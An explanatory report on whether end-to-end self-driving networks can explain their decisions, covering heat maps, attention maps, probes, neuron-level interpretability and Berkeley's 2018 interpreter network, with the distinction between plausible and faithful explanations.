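# Can deep-learning driving systems explain their decisions? Interpreter networks and the limits of after-the-fact explanation

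## What it means for a driving network to explain itself

A self-driving car needs software that turns readings from its cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. For a long time engineers built that software as a chain of separate modules that detect lanes and other road users, locate the car, choose a path and follow it. Many newer systems replace most of the chain with a single neural network that learns from recordings of human drivers. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the tradeoff between the two designs. In a modular system engineers can trace a mistake to the module that made it, although mistakes also accumulate as they pass down the chain. End-to-end learning, which runs from sensor input straight to driving commands, tunes every stage for the final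 task but removes the readable steps in between.

When a car driven by a neural network brakes on a street that looks empty, no one can find the reason in a line of code. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to explain such decisions with a highlighted patch of the camera image, a named concept on a screen, or a sentence in plain English. Checking whether a sentence names what actually made the car brake is much harder than writing one that fits the scene.

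### From sensor readings to a path

A driving policy is a learned function that maps what the car senses to a control command or a planned path. The planner chooses the car's path for the next few seconds and outputs it as a trajectory, a list of future positions with a time attached to each. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner takes in data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), forms a high-level summary of the surroundings, chooses what the car should do next and outputs a trajectory.

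Several recent research planners share a layout that *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The perception stages turn the sensor data into a set of queries, Q. Each query is a list of numbers for one nearby object or piece of the map, with an estimated position, speed and type. The planner combines Q with the car's own state, e, to compute the trajectory a = f(Q, e), which consists of two coordinates for each future time step.

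Both f and the perception stages before it contain layers of hidden units. Each hidden unit is a number. The network computes it by multiplying each number in the layer below by a learned weight, adding the products and passing the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer repeats the procedure on the results. A large planner has millions of these units, and one braking command can depend on a great many of them.

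The weights come from training. In imitation learning, the usual method for these planners, a training program runs the network on a recorded scene, measures how far its trajectory lies from the one the human driver took, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the gap. A common measure of the gap is the average displacement error over T time steps:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖planned position at t − recorded position at t‖

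Every term in that formula concerns the final path. None rewards a particular unit for representing a cyclist or a red light, so each unit takes on whatever role helped lower the error, and nobody records what that role is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, says that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) had already made the point about driving: "There are no explainable states or labels in such a network."

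People can sometimes label the units one by one afterwards, but Barez and colleagues describe two obstacles. A single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, and a network may rely on some reusable piece of information that people have no word for.

### Who asks, and for what

Passengers mostly want to know that the car has noticed what they have noticed. In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) say that users need an easy way to understand what the system is doing and why, both to build their confidence in it and to keep that confidence in proportion.

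A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of a test car and takes over when it errs, needs to learn within seconds what the car will do next. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment that compared warnings of four and seven seconds before a takeover. With the shorter warning, people reacted faster but took over worse. They also describe how researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of black sticker on a 35 mph sign, which a Tesla read as 85 and accelerated. A message such as "the speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have shown anyone on board what had gone wrong, but only if it reported what the driving system read. A separate network generating the explanation might have read the sign correctly, and its message would have hidden the fault.

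Engineers want to find the fault so that they can repair it, and investigators want to find it after a crash. Investigators are the most vulnerable to a misleading explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", a thought experiment in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen, so the car's records are nearly all the evidence. Winfield and colleagues write that an investigator needs to know the events leading up to an accident and, ideally, details of the machine's internal decision process before it. A log of explanations that merely sound right could lead investigators to the wrong cause.

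Researchers have not always said which of these people their explanations are for. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts the audience into end users and society, technical staff, and regulators together with insurers. Of the 135 papers covered by the review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), only 67 specified an audience. The omission matters because the kind of explanation that helps a passenger can be useless to an investigator.

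### Plausible and faithful

The terms for that difference come from research on language software. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by humans. Training makes its explanations more like what a human would write, but does not check them against the model they are supposed to explain.

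Driving research has this problem from the start because its human explanations come from people watching video. Kim and colleagues concede that their written explanations often give an observer's reasons rather than the driver's, and that no one can collect a true record of what the controller was "thinking".

Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. A measurable benefit to users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing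 to do with the model's reasoning.

A toy planner, invented here for illustration, makes the gap easy to see. It has two hidden units. Unit H is 1 when the car's ego history, the record of its own recent speeds and positions, shows it already slowing, and 0 otherwise. Unit L is 1 when the car ahead is stopping, and 0 otherwise. The command is

braking = 0.9 × H + 0.1 × L

In 95 of 100 test scenes, both units are on and braking is 1.0. In the other five, only H is on, for example because the car is slowing for a red light with no car in front. A narrator that always outputs "the car ahead is stopping" would agree with human captioners in 95 of the 100 scenes, because they give that reason whenever both units are on. Deleting the lead car from one of those 95 scenes, while leaving the ego history unchanged, lowers braking from 1.0 to 0.9. Switching off H instead lowers it to 0.1.

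The narrator's sentence may be true of the whole episode, since the toy car was probably slowing because the car ahead had begun to slow a moment earlier. A passenger might reasonably accept that explanation, but an engineer could not, because it gives the wrong prediction in other situations. If the lead car brakes hard while the toy car is cruising at a steady speed, anyone who believed the narrator would expect a firm stop, but L is 1, H is 0, and braking is only 0.1.

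The weights are made up, but real planners take a similar shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that "drive by inertia", continuing their recent motion when they should respond to the road. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), simple planners that used the car's own status and no camera achieved competitive scores on older benchmarks. Newer tests try to prevent this. NAVSIM, for example, filters out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed, and its developers found that a status-only planner was no longer competitive with planners that use sensors.

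### Two ways to test for faithfulness

Deleting the lead car was a behavioural test, which changes the input and observes the output. Reading the weights 0.9 and 0.1 off the formula was a mechanistic test, which identifies the steps of the computation that determine the result and how much each contributes. The two tests agree in the toy example because the formula is short and fully visible, but they can disagree in a network with millions of units.

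Guo and colleagues ran a deletion test on the planner SparseDrive, using the public nuScenes driving recordings. They kept the trained planner frozen, replaced its query for one perceived object with a neutral placeholder, and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. This test alters the network's internals, but its evidence is still the change in output. The researchers then compared each shift with a separate estimate, based on the object's position, speed and type, of whether it could physically affect the car. Overall, relevant objects moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one did. An explanation that named only the obvious car ahead would be right for the average frame, but could omit a major influence on the plan in a frame that mattered. Removing the irrelevant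 objects altogether changed the official accuracy scores by less than 0.1 metres, so the problem would not have shown up in those scores.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured how far a behavioural test can mislead, using a language model unrelated to driving. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, puzzles that chain together two to six invented facts, and had it write out each intermediate step before its answer. For the behavioural test, they changed the word in one written step and let the model carry on. The answer switched to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. For the mechanistic test, they left the written text alone and overwrote the hidden units at that step with values from a run in which the step had come out differently. That switched the answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they overwrote a random position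 and 83% when they overwrote the underlying fact in the question.

The answer did depend on most of the written steps, but the text-editing test still overstated how many. One explanation is that a model can reread an altered transcript and follow it, whether or not it would have relied on the original step. The test overstated the number most on the easiest puzzles. These were small models on artificial puzzles, and the exact figures will not apply to cars, but the overestimate is a good reason to treat a behavioural score as an upper limit.

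Mechanistic evidence also has weaknesses. It takes a lot of time and resources to gather, and Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may confirm one real pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through proxy measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

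Papers use the terms "behavioural" and "mechanistic" differently. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call faithfulness "behavioural" when an observer judges it from the model's text and actions without intervening, and they count edits to the text as "mechanistic" evidence. In this report, editing the text and then checking the output is a behavioural test.

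### Four places to attach an explanation

How much an explanation can promise depends on where it connects to the planner.

In the loosest connection, a second network sees only the video and the car's trajectory and writes a reason for the behaviour, which Kim and colleagues at Berkeley call a rationalization. This works on any car, even one whose maker keeps the planner secret, but in principle it can offer only plausibility. Swapping the toy planner's two weights, so that the lead car counts for 0.9 and ego history for 0.1, leaves braking in the 95 common scenes at exactly 1.0. Because the second network sees only the scene and the braking, it must give the same reason for both planners in those scenes.

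Barez and colleagues point to models whose inputs and outputs match even though one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Yet some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. If it held for every possible input, a model's behaviour would reveal how it reasons, but in practice nobody observes every possible input.

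Some in-car voice assistants have even less information about the car's driving decisions. The Gemini assistant in Waymo's newest robotaxi runs separately from the driving system and "does not have access to real-time driving data", according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). It can change the cabin temperature and request a pullover, but without that data it cannot report why the car has just braked.

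An interpreter network can instead read the planner's hidden units while the planner drives. The Berkeley group's introspective explanations aim to do this by tying the sentence to the driving network's internal state. Access to the hidden units can reveal whether the network registered the cyclist, but not whether it used that information in its decision. In the toy example, an interpreter reading unit L would report the stopping car with perfect accuracy but would not detect the weight of 0.1. The explanation also remains post-hoc in the sense that the decision does not depend on it, and the car would drive exactly the same without the interpreter.

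*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares two ways to test descriptions of a network's hidden state. The first measures how well the state can be rebuilt from the description, but competing descriptions can do equally well on this test. The second alters the state and checks whether the model responds as the description implies, and only this test bears directly on faithfulness.

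A concept layer makes the explanation part of the decision process. Its units learn to represent named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the later stages compute the trajectory from them. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) put such a layer into a Motional test car. In theory, this position offers the strongest guarantee of the four, because a consideration that is not among the named concepts cannot influence the trajectory.

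The guarantee has two conditions. First, only the named concepts may pass through the layer. Barez and colleagues note that some newer designs regain accuracy by letting unnamed information through as well. Second, each unit must represent the concept it is labelled with. In the toy example, a unit labelled "lead car stopping" could have learned to follow the car's own slowing instead and would still match its label in 95 of 100 scenes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such designs should face the same tests as any other explanation, since a model's "inherent" interpretability is only a claim until someone has checked it. A strict layer also requires its designers to know in advance which concepts matter, and the system drives worse if they leave one out.

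The last option is to have the driving model write its reason first and plan second. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, take in images and text and produce both language and a trajectory. Foutter and colleagues write the process as a product of two probabilities, where o is what the car observes, z the reasoning text and a the trajectory:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The first factor produces the text from the observation o, and the second produces the trajectory from both the text and o. The text comes early enough to shape the plan, which a parallel narrator's text cannot do, but the images can still affect the trajectory directly. A model could therefore write that the car ahead is stopping and then brake because of its ego history. Foutter and colleagues point out that the text and the manoeuvre can agree every time in such a model, so agreement is necessary for faithfulness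 but not sufficient.

A real guarantee would require the second factor to reduce to π(a | z), so that the trajectory depends only on the text. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would then produce a right turn, whatever the camera showed. The text would also have to include everything the car needs to steer, down to the position of the kerb, which would make it too detailed for most passengers to want to read.

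## Heat maps and hidden-unit probes in steering networks

Early explanations of steering networks were heat maps. Engineers took a frame from the car's camera and brightened the parts that seemed to matter to the steering, so anyone could see whether the network had picked up the lane line or the shadow next to it. These heat maps require no vocabulary or human captions, and a car can display them as it drives. Other researchers have studied the hidden units themselves and tried to name them.

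### PilotNet and VisualBackProp

In 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA was road-testing a network, later named PilotNet, that turned the image from a single front-facing camera directly into a steering command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the network, which has about 250,000 learned weights and is tiny by present standards. A fixed step normalizes the image, then five convolutional layers slide small filters across it that respond wherever a learned pattern appears. Each filter produces a grid of hidden units called a feature map, where each position corresponds to a position in the image. Three fully connected layers then combine all the positions into one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius.

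NVIDIA had collected about 72 hours of human driving by then and trained the network on the stretches where the driver kept to a lane. On a typical trip through Monmouth County, New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Its only training signal was the steering angle, with no labelled road edges. Yet when the engineers plotted feature maps from its first two layers, the maps for a picture of an unpaved road clearly showed the road's outline, while those for a picture of a forest showed mostly noise.

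The plots showed that early layers responded to road edges, but not that the steering depended on them. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, proposed a way to trace the network's activity back to the pixels. They reasoned that deep feature maps hold mostly relevant information but are coarse, while shallow ones are sharp but cluttered. Their method uses the deep maps to select from the shallow ones:

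1. Run the network on an image as usual and keep the feature maps of every convolutional layer.
2. Average the maps within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid before it.
4. Multiply the two grids position by position, so that a spot stays bright only if both layers were active there.
5. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid down, and continue until it reaches the size of the input image. Then rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

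Suppose a lane line scores 3 in the shallow grid and 2 in the deep grid, while a crosswalk stripe scores 5 and 0. Multiplying the two grids gives 6 for the lane line and 0 for the stripe, so the stripe vanishes from the heat map even though the shallow layer responded to it more strongly. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) includes a PilotNet map with a similar pattern, in which lane lines and the bases of cars are bright and a nearly horizontal crosswalk line is dark.

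VisualBackProp takes about 2 milliseconds per image, which made it fast enough for a monitor in the test car. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that divides the network's output among its units one layer at a time, takes nearly 25. The two methods gave similar heat maps, but the researchers compared them only by eye and noted that no standard measure of quality existed. VisualBackProp also helped with debugging. On one sharp turn, a test network's steering-wheel angle was off by about 21 degrees, and the heat map showed that the network had picked up a poor visual cue.

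The mathematics behind the method covers less than the pictures suggest. The paper defines a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer as a sum over every path P that leads there from the pixel X:

φ(X) = γ(X) × Σ_P Π_e [a_e / (a_e + b_e)] × w_e

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value. Each connection e along the path has a weight w_e and leads to a unit with activation a_e and bias b_e, a learned offset. VisualBackProp computes a simpler quantity, in which c is a constant:

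φ_VBP(X) = c × γ(X) × Σ_P Π_e a_e

The formula no longer includes the weights. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the two quantities stay close when the filters are small. But both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, and PilotNet computes its steering command three layers later. If an engineer reversed the sign of the final layer, the car would steer left wherever it used to steer right, but the heat map would be identical.

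NVIDIA's 2017 paper therefore reports a separate test of whether the bright pixels mattered to the steering. The researchers divided each of 200 images into a highlighted region and a background. The highlighted region contained every pixel above a brightness threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin chosen by trial. They shifted only the highlighted region sideways, fed the altered image to PilotNet and recorded the change in 1/r. They then repeated this with only the background shifted, and again with the whole image shifted. Moving the highlighted region changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole image, while moving the background changed it far less.

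This was a fairly good behavioural test. It showed that most of what PilotNet steered by lay inside the highlighted region. It could not show which object mattered, because a lane line and a parked car in the same region moved together. Bojarski and colleagues reported the median over the 200 images, which could hide frames where the background mattered a lot. They also did not try shifting a region of equal size chosen at random, or by a simple rule such as "anything that looks like a road edge", so the test cannot show how much better VisualBackProp does than a crude guess.

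### Attention maps and causal filtering

VisualBackProp works on a finished network from the outside. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the heat map into the steering network. Their convolutional layers reduced each camera frame to a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers in each cell. The network then computed a score s_i for every cell from its contents and from a running memory of earlier frames, and turned the scores into attention weights:

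α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The 200 weights added up to 1. The network multiplied each cell's 64 numbers by that cell's weight before passing them to the layers that chose the steering, so a cell with a weight near zero could contribute almost nothing. The weights formed an attention map when displayed over the camera image, and they were part of the computation that steered the car.

Adding attention did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On seven hours of recordings from the company Comma.ai, the steering angles predicted by networks with attention differed from the human driver's by 2.44 to 2.56 degrees on average, and those of a network without attention differed by 2.54 degrees. The difference between the two kinds of network was just as small on two other sets of recordings.

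A large attention weight still does not mean that the steering depended on what was in the cell. Kim and Canny explain that this is because the attention stage has to pick out everything that might matter, and later layers then determine what does, much as a person notices something at the edge of vision and then looks straight at it to identify it. For example, the network put weight on trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

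A step called causal filtering then separates the areas that affect the steering prediction from those that don't. A program scatters 500 points over the map, with more points where attention is high, and groups nearby points into blobs. For each blob, it draws an outline, sets every pixel inside it to zero, runs the network again and measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes. The blob stays on the map only if blacking it out makes a difference to the prediction.

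In the Comma.ai recordings, 62% of the blobs failed the test, as did 58% in a set from a Hyundai research centre, measured by number of blobs rather than highlighted area. Someone watching the unfiltered map on a dashboard would have seen more false leads than real influences, with no way to tell them apart. Raw attention is therefore best read as a list of possible influences.

The breadth of the map depended partly on a training setting. Kim and Canny used a penalty, λ, that made the network spread its attention more widely. Raising λ from 0 to 10 and then 20 produced visibly broader maps, while the average error on the Comma.ai recordings went from 2.52 to 2.56 to 2.44 degrees. Networks that steered about equally well therefore produced different attention maps.

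Causal filtering can also discard something important, because it blacks out one blob at a time. If a network can steer by either the left or the right lane line, hiding either one alone changes the steering little. The filter could then remove both lines from the map, even though hiding both at once would leave the network with no line to follow. Steering networks do seem to switch cues in this way. In one pair of consecutive frames in the VisualBackProp paper, the left lane marking disappears and the highlight moves to the right one. Black patches on the road were also absent from the training data, so some of the change in steering may be a reaction to the patch itself.

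Attention maps are still in use, and Kim's group at Berkeley later used them to link a sentence-writing network to a steering network. Anything built on unfiltered attention has the same problem of false leads.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Some heat maps look convincing even when the network behind them has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular heat-map methods on image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learned computation should change.

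Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, did change. So did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals, hardly changed. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in any picture without using a trained network. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it, had become meaningless.

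In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, so an engineer checking that picture by eye would have seen nothing wrong.

VisualBackProp was not among the methods they listed, but it never uses PilotNet's three fully connected layers. Filling those layers with random numbers would therefore leave the heat map unchanged, even though the car would steer at random. This objection does not apply to NVIDIA's shift test, because it measures the steering command itself.

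A weakness of the randomization test, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), is that its results depend on the images and the task. When pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A method that fails on a photograph of a single bird may therefore still be useful on crowded scenes, such as most roads. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the "correct" map for a network looks like, so any test has to be indirect.

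Even a perfectly faithful heat map would show where the decisive pixels were but not why they mattered. The same bright patch over a cyclist could appear whether the car brakes because the cyclist is close, moves left to overtake, or holds its speed because the cyclist is turning off. VisualBackProp's values run from 0 to 1, so they do not show whether a parked car made the network steer left or right. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), discussing Kim and Canny's maps, notes that a heat map may not satisfy the engineer building the steering system.

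One remedy is to show named reasons alongside the heat map. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention-based network trained to choose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and to select any of 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green". Its action scores feed into the part that selects reasons, so that each reason fits the action. The researchers grade the network by whether the action and reason both match the data set's labels and form one of 33 sensible pairs. This tests plausibility more strictly than grading the two separately, but it does not measure faithfulness. A network that stopped because of a shadow but selected "obstacle: pedestrian" would still be graded correct whenever the labels included a pedestrian.

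### What a probe can show

A probe supplies the names that a heat map lacks, and it takes them from the hidden units. To build one, researchers run the finished driving network on many frames and record its hidden units as a list of numbers, h. People label each frame for some concept, such as whether a cyclist is present. The researchers then fit a small formula that predicts the label from h while the driving network stays frozen:

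p(cyclist) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weights in the list w, one for each hidden unit, define a direction in the space of possible hidden states. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler way to find such a direction, by averaging the hidden states that a concept produces in many contexts.

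If the probe is correct on new frames, the hidden units contain information about cyclists that is easy to extract, but the driving policy may not use it. A network trained on camera images may contain much information that its later layers ignore, and the probe's success depends on w, which the researchers fitted, rather than on the weights the policy applies to the same units.

Experiments on image networks show that a hidden unit with an obvious label is not necessarily one the network relies on. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind deleted hidden units, also called neurons, from image classifiers. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports that they compared easily interpreted neurons, such as "cat neurons" that respond to cats, with the rest. Deleting the cat neurons had little effect on performance, though it might have been expected to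 ruin the network's recognition of cats.

An intervention can turn a probe into evidence about use. Researchers can subtract from the hidden state the part that the probe reads,

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) × w

and let the network continue from h′. After the subtraction w · h′ is zero, so the probe finds no trace of the concept along its direction. If the trajectory then changes, the policy was using something in that direction. In the toy planner from the previous section, a probe on unit L would get a perfect score, yet removing L would barely change the braking. In a large network an unchanged trajectory is harder to interpret, since the same information may survive in other units.

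### Sparse autoencoders and single neurons

A probe finds only the concepts that someone thought to label. Researchers would prefer to identify whatever concepts the network has learned, but for several years most of them thought that single neurons were the wrong units to study. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

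The sparse autoencoder was meant to undo this mixing. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the hidden state as a sum of many possible features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly its feature is present, and training pushes nearly all the f values to zero for any one input. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Early results on small language models raised great hopes, but Astral Codex Ten recounts how those hopes faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, features with precise names also responded to many other things, and on practical tasks such as lie detection the method generally did no better than simpler ones.

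In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, attributes much of the apparent muddle to flawed network designs and weak tools. When Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with modern design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, by a preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs.

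IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a pointed, V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. The neuron responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces as well, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% may reflect a looser standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind,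 said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, especially in combination with others.

In a later study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated roles.

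Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. These checks go further than a probe because they test what the rest of the network does with a neuron. The practical benefits so far are modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

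These studies examined image and language models, not driving networks. Their results may carry over in part to a VLA, which includes a language model, but researchers would need separate evidence to link hidden units to a trajectory. Shone and Dunlap can describe a neuron's contribution by the words it makes more likely. A PilotNet neuron instead shifts 1/r up or down, and researchers would have to find out in which scenes it does so and by how much. There is also contrary evidence from vision. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that single neurons in AlexNet, an image network, gave a less complete and less understandable account than principal components, or directions that run across many neurons. Cammarata blames older designs like AlexNet for the muddle, and PilotNet dates from the same era. Makers of commercial driving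 systems rarely publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot be sure what designs they use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the same uncertainty about the unpublished designs of AI laboratories.

### Language models that describe activations

Labelling neurons one at a time produces a list of what each one represents, but a passenger or an investigator wants an explanation in sentences. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take in another network's hidden units and describe them in plain English. A language model that did this for a planner would be an interpreter network.

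Giving a describer access to a network's hidden units does not guarantee that it uses them. Since 2025 researchers have asked whether these descriptions contain anything that could not have been guessed from the input. A driving network's hidden units carry a good deal of information about the camera image, so a describer could detect a cyclist and a wet road from them and then write what any sensible person would write about that scene. The description would be fluent and probably true, but an engineer would learn nothing about the network from it that the video had not already shown.

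Descriptions of a neuron can also be right about what activates it but miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the name "John". It does this both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

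In a fair test, a describer with access to the hidden units would have to outperform one given only the camera image. The scenes that can separate them are those where the network makes an error, such as the altered speed sign that a Tesla read as 85 mph. Someone looking at the picture might well write "35", so a describer that produced "85" would have found the misreading inside the network. Adebayo and colleagues' check also applies here. If the describer produced the same sentence after someone had scrambled the driving network's weights, the sentence could not have come from anything the network had learned. Passing both tests would show that the description reports the network's state. To learn whether the car accelerated because of the misread sign, researchers would still have to change the hidden state until the describer produced "35" and see whether the car slowed down.

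## Berkeley's 2018 network that writes reasons for another network

By 2018, Kim and colleagues at Berkeley had trained one network, the controller, to drive from video and a second, the interpreter, to write what the car was doing and why. They made three versions of the interpreter, two with a link to the controller's attention map and one without, so their results give some idea of what the link adds.

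The group hoped that explanations would help people accept the car, predict what it would do and communicate with it. They thought a rationalization helps mainly with acceptance, while an introspective explanation should help with all three because it represents a causal relationship between the controller's input and its actions.

### How the two networks fit together

The controller extends the attention network that Kim and Canny had published a year earlier. Ten times a second, it takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera, shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels, along with data on the car's motion and route. Five convolutional layers turn the frames into a grid of 12 by 20 cells, with a list of 64 numbers, x_i, in each cell. As in the earlier network, each cell has an attention weight, α_i, and the controller adds up the weighted cells to get a single list:

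y = Σ_i α_i x_i

Later layers, which keep a running memory of earlier frames, compute an acceleration and a change of course from y.

During training, a program compares both outputs with what the human driver did, and adds a penalty for spreading attention widely:

L_c = Σ_t [(a_t − â_t)² + (c_t − ĉ_t)² + λ_c H(α_t)]

Here a_t and c_t are the driver's acceleration and change of course at time t, and â_t and ĉ_t are the controller's predictions. H, the entropy of the attention map, is 0 when one cell has all the weight and about 5.5 when all 240 cells share it equally. A larger λ_c therefore concentrates the weight on fewer regions. Kim and Canny's earlier penalty had the opposite effect.

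The group then froze the controller and trained the second network, so this training could not change the driving. This sentence network receives a stretch of video, along with the acceleration and change of course that the controller predicted, which it has to explain. It writes one word at a time, first describing the action ("the car slows down") and then explaining it ("because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red"). For each word, another attention stage weights each video frame.

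In the version with the tightest link, called strongly aligned attention, the sentence network takes the controller's weighted sums y as its visual input and has no attention map of its own. A region to which the controller gave almost no weight therefore adds almost nothing to that input.

In weakly aligned attention, the sentence network computes its own map, α^j, and training pulls that map towards the controller's map, α^c, with a second penalty:

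L_a = λ_a Σ_t Σ_i α^c_{t,i} (log α^c_{t,i} − log α^j_{t,i})

The double sum totals the Kullback-Leibler divergence over all frames. This is a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another, and it is zero when the two maps are identical. Suppose the controller puts 0.9 of its weight on a cyclist and 0.1 on a tree. If the sentence network splits its weight evenly between them, the divergence is 0.37. If it puts 0.1 on the cyclist and 0.9 on the tree, the divergence is 1.76. The controller's weight multiplies every term, so the penalty is largest when the sentence network gives little weight to a region that the controller relied on heavily. The constant λ_a, which was 10 in the experiments, sets the strength of this penalty.

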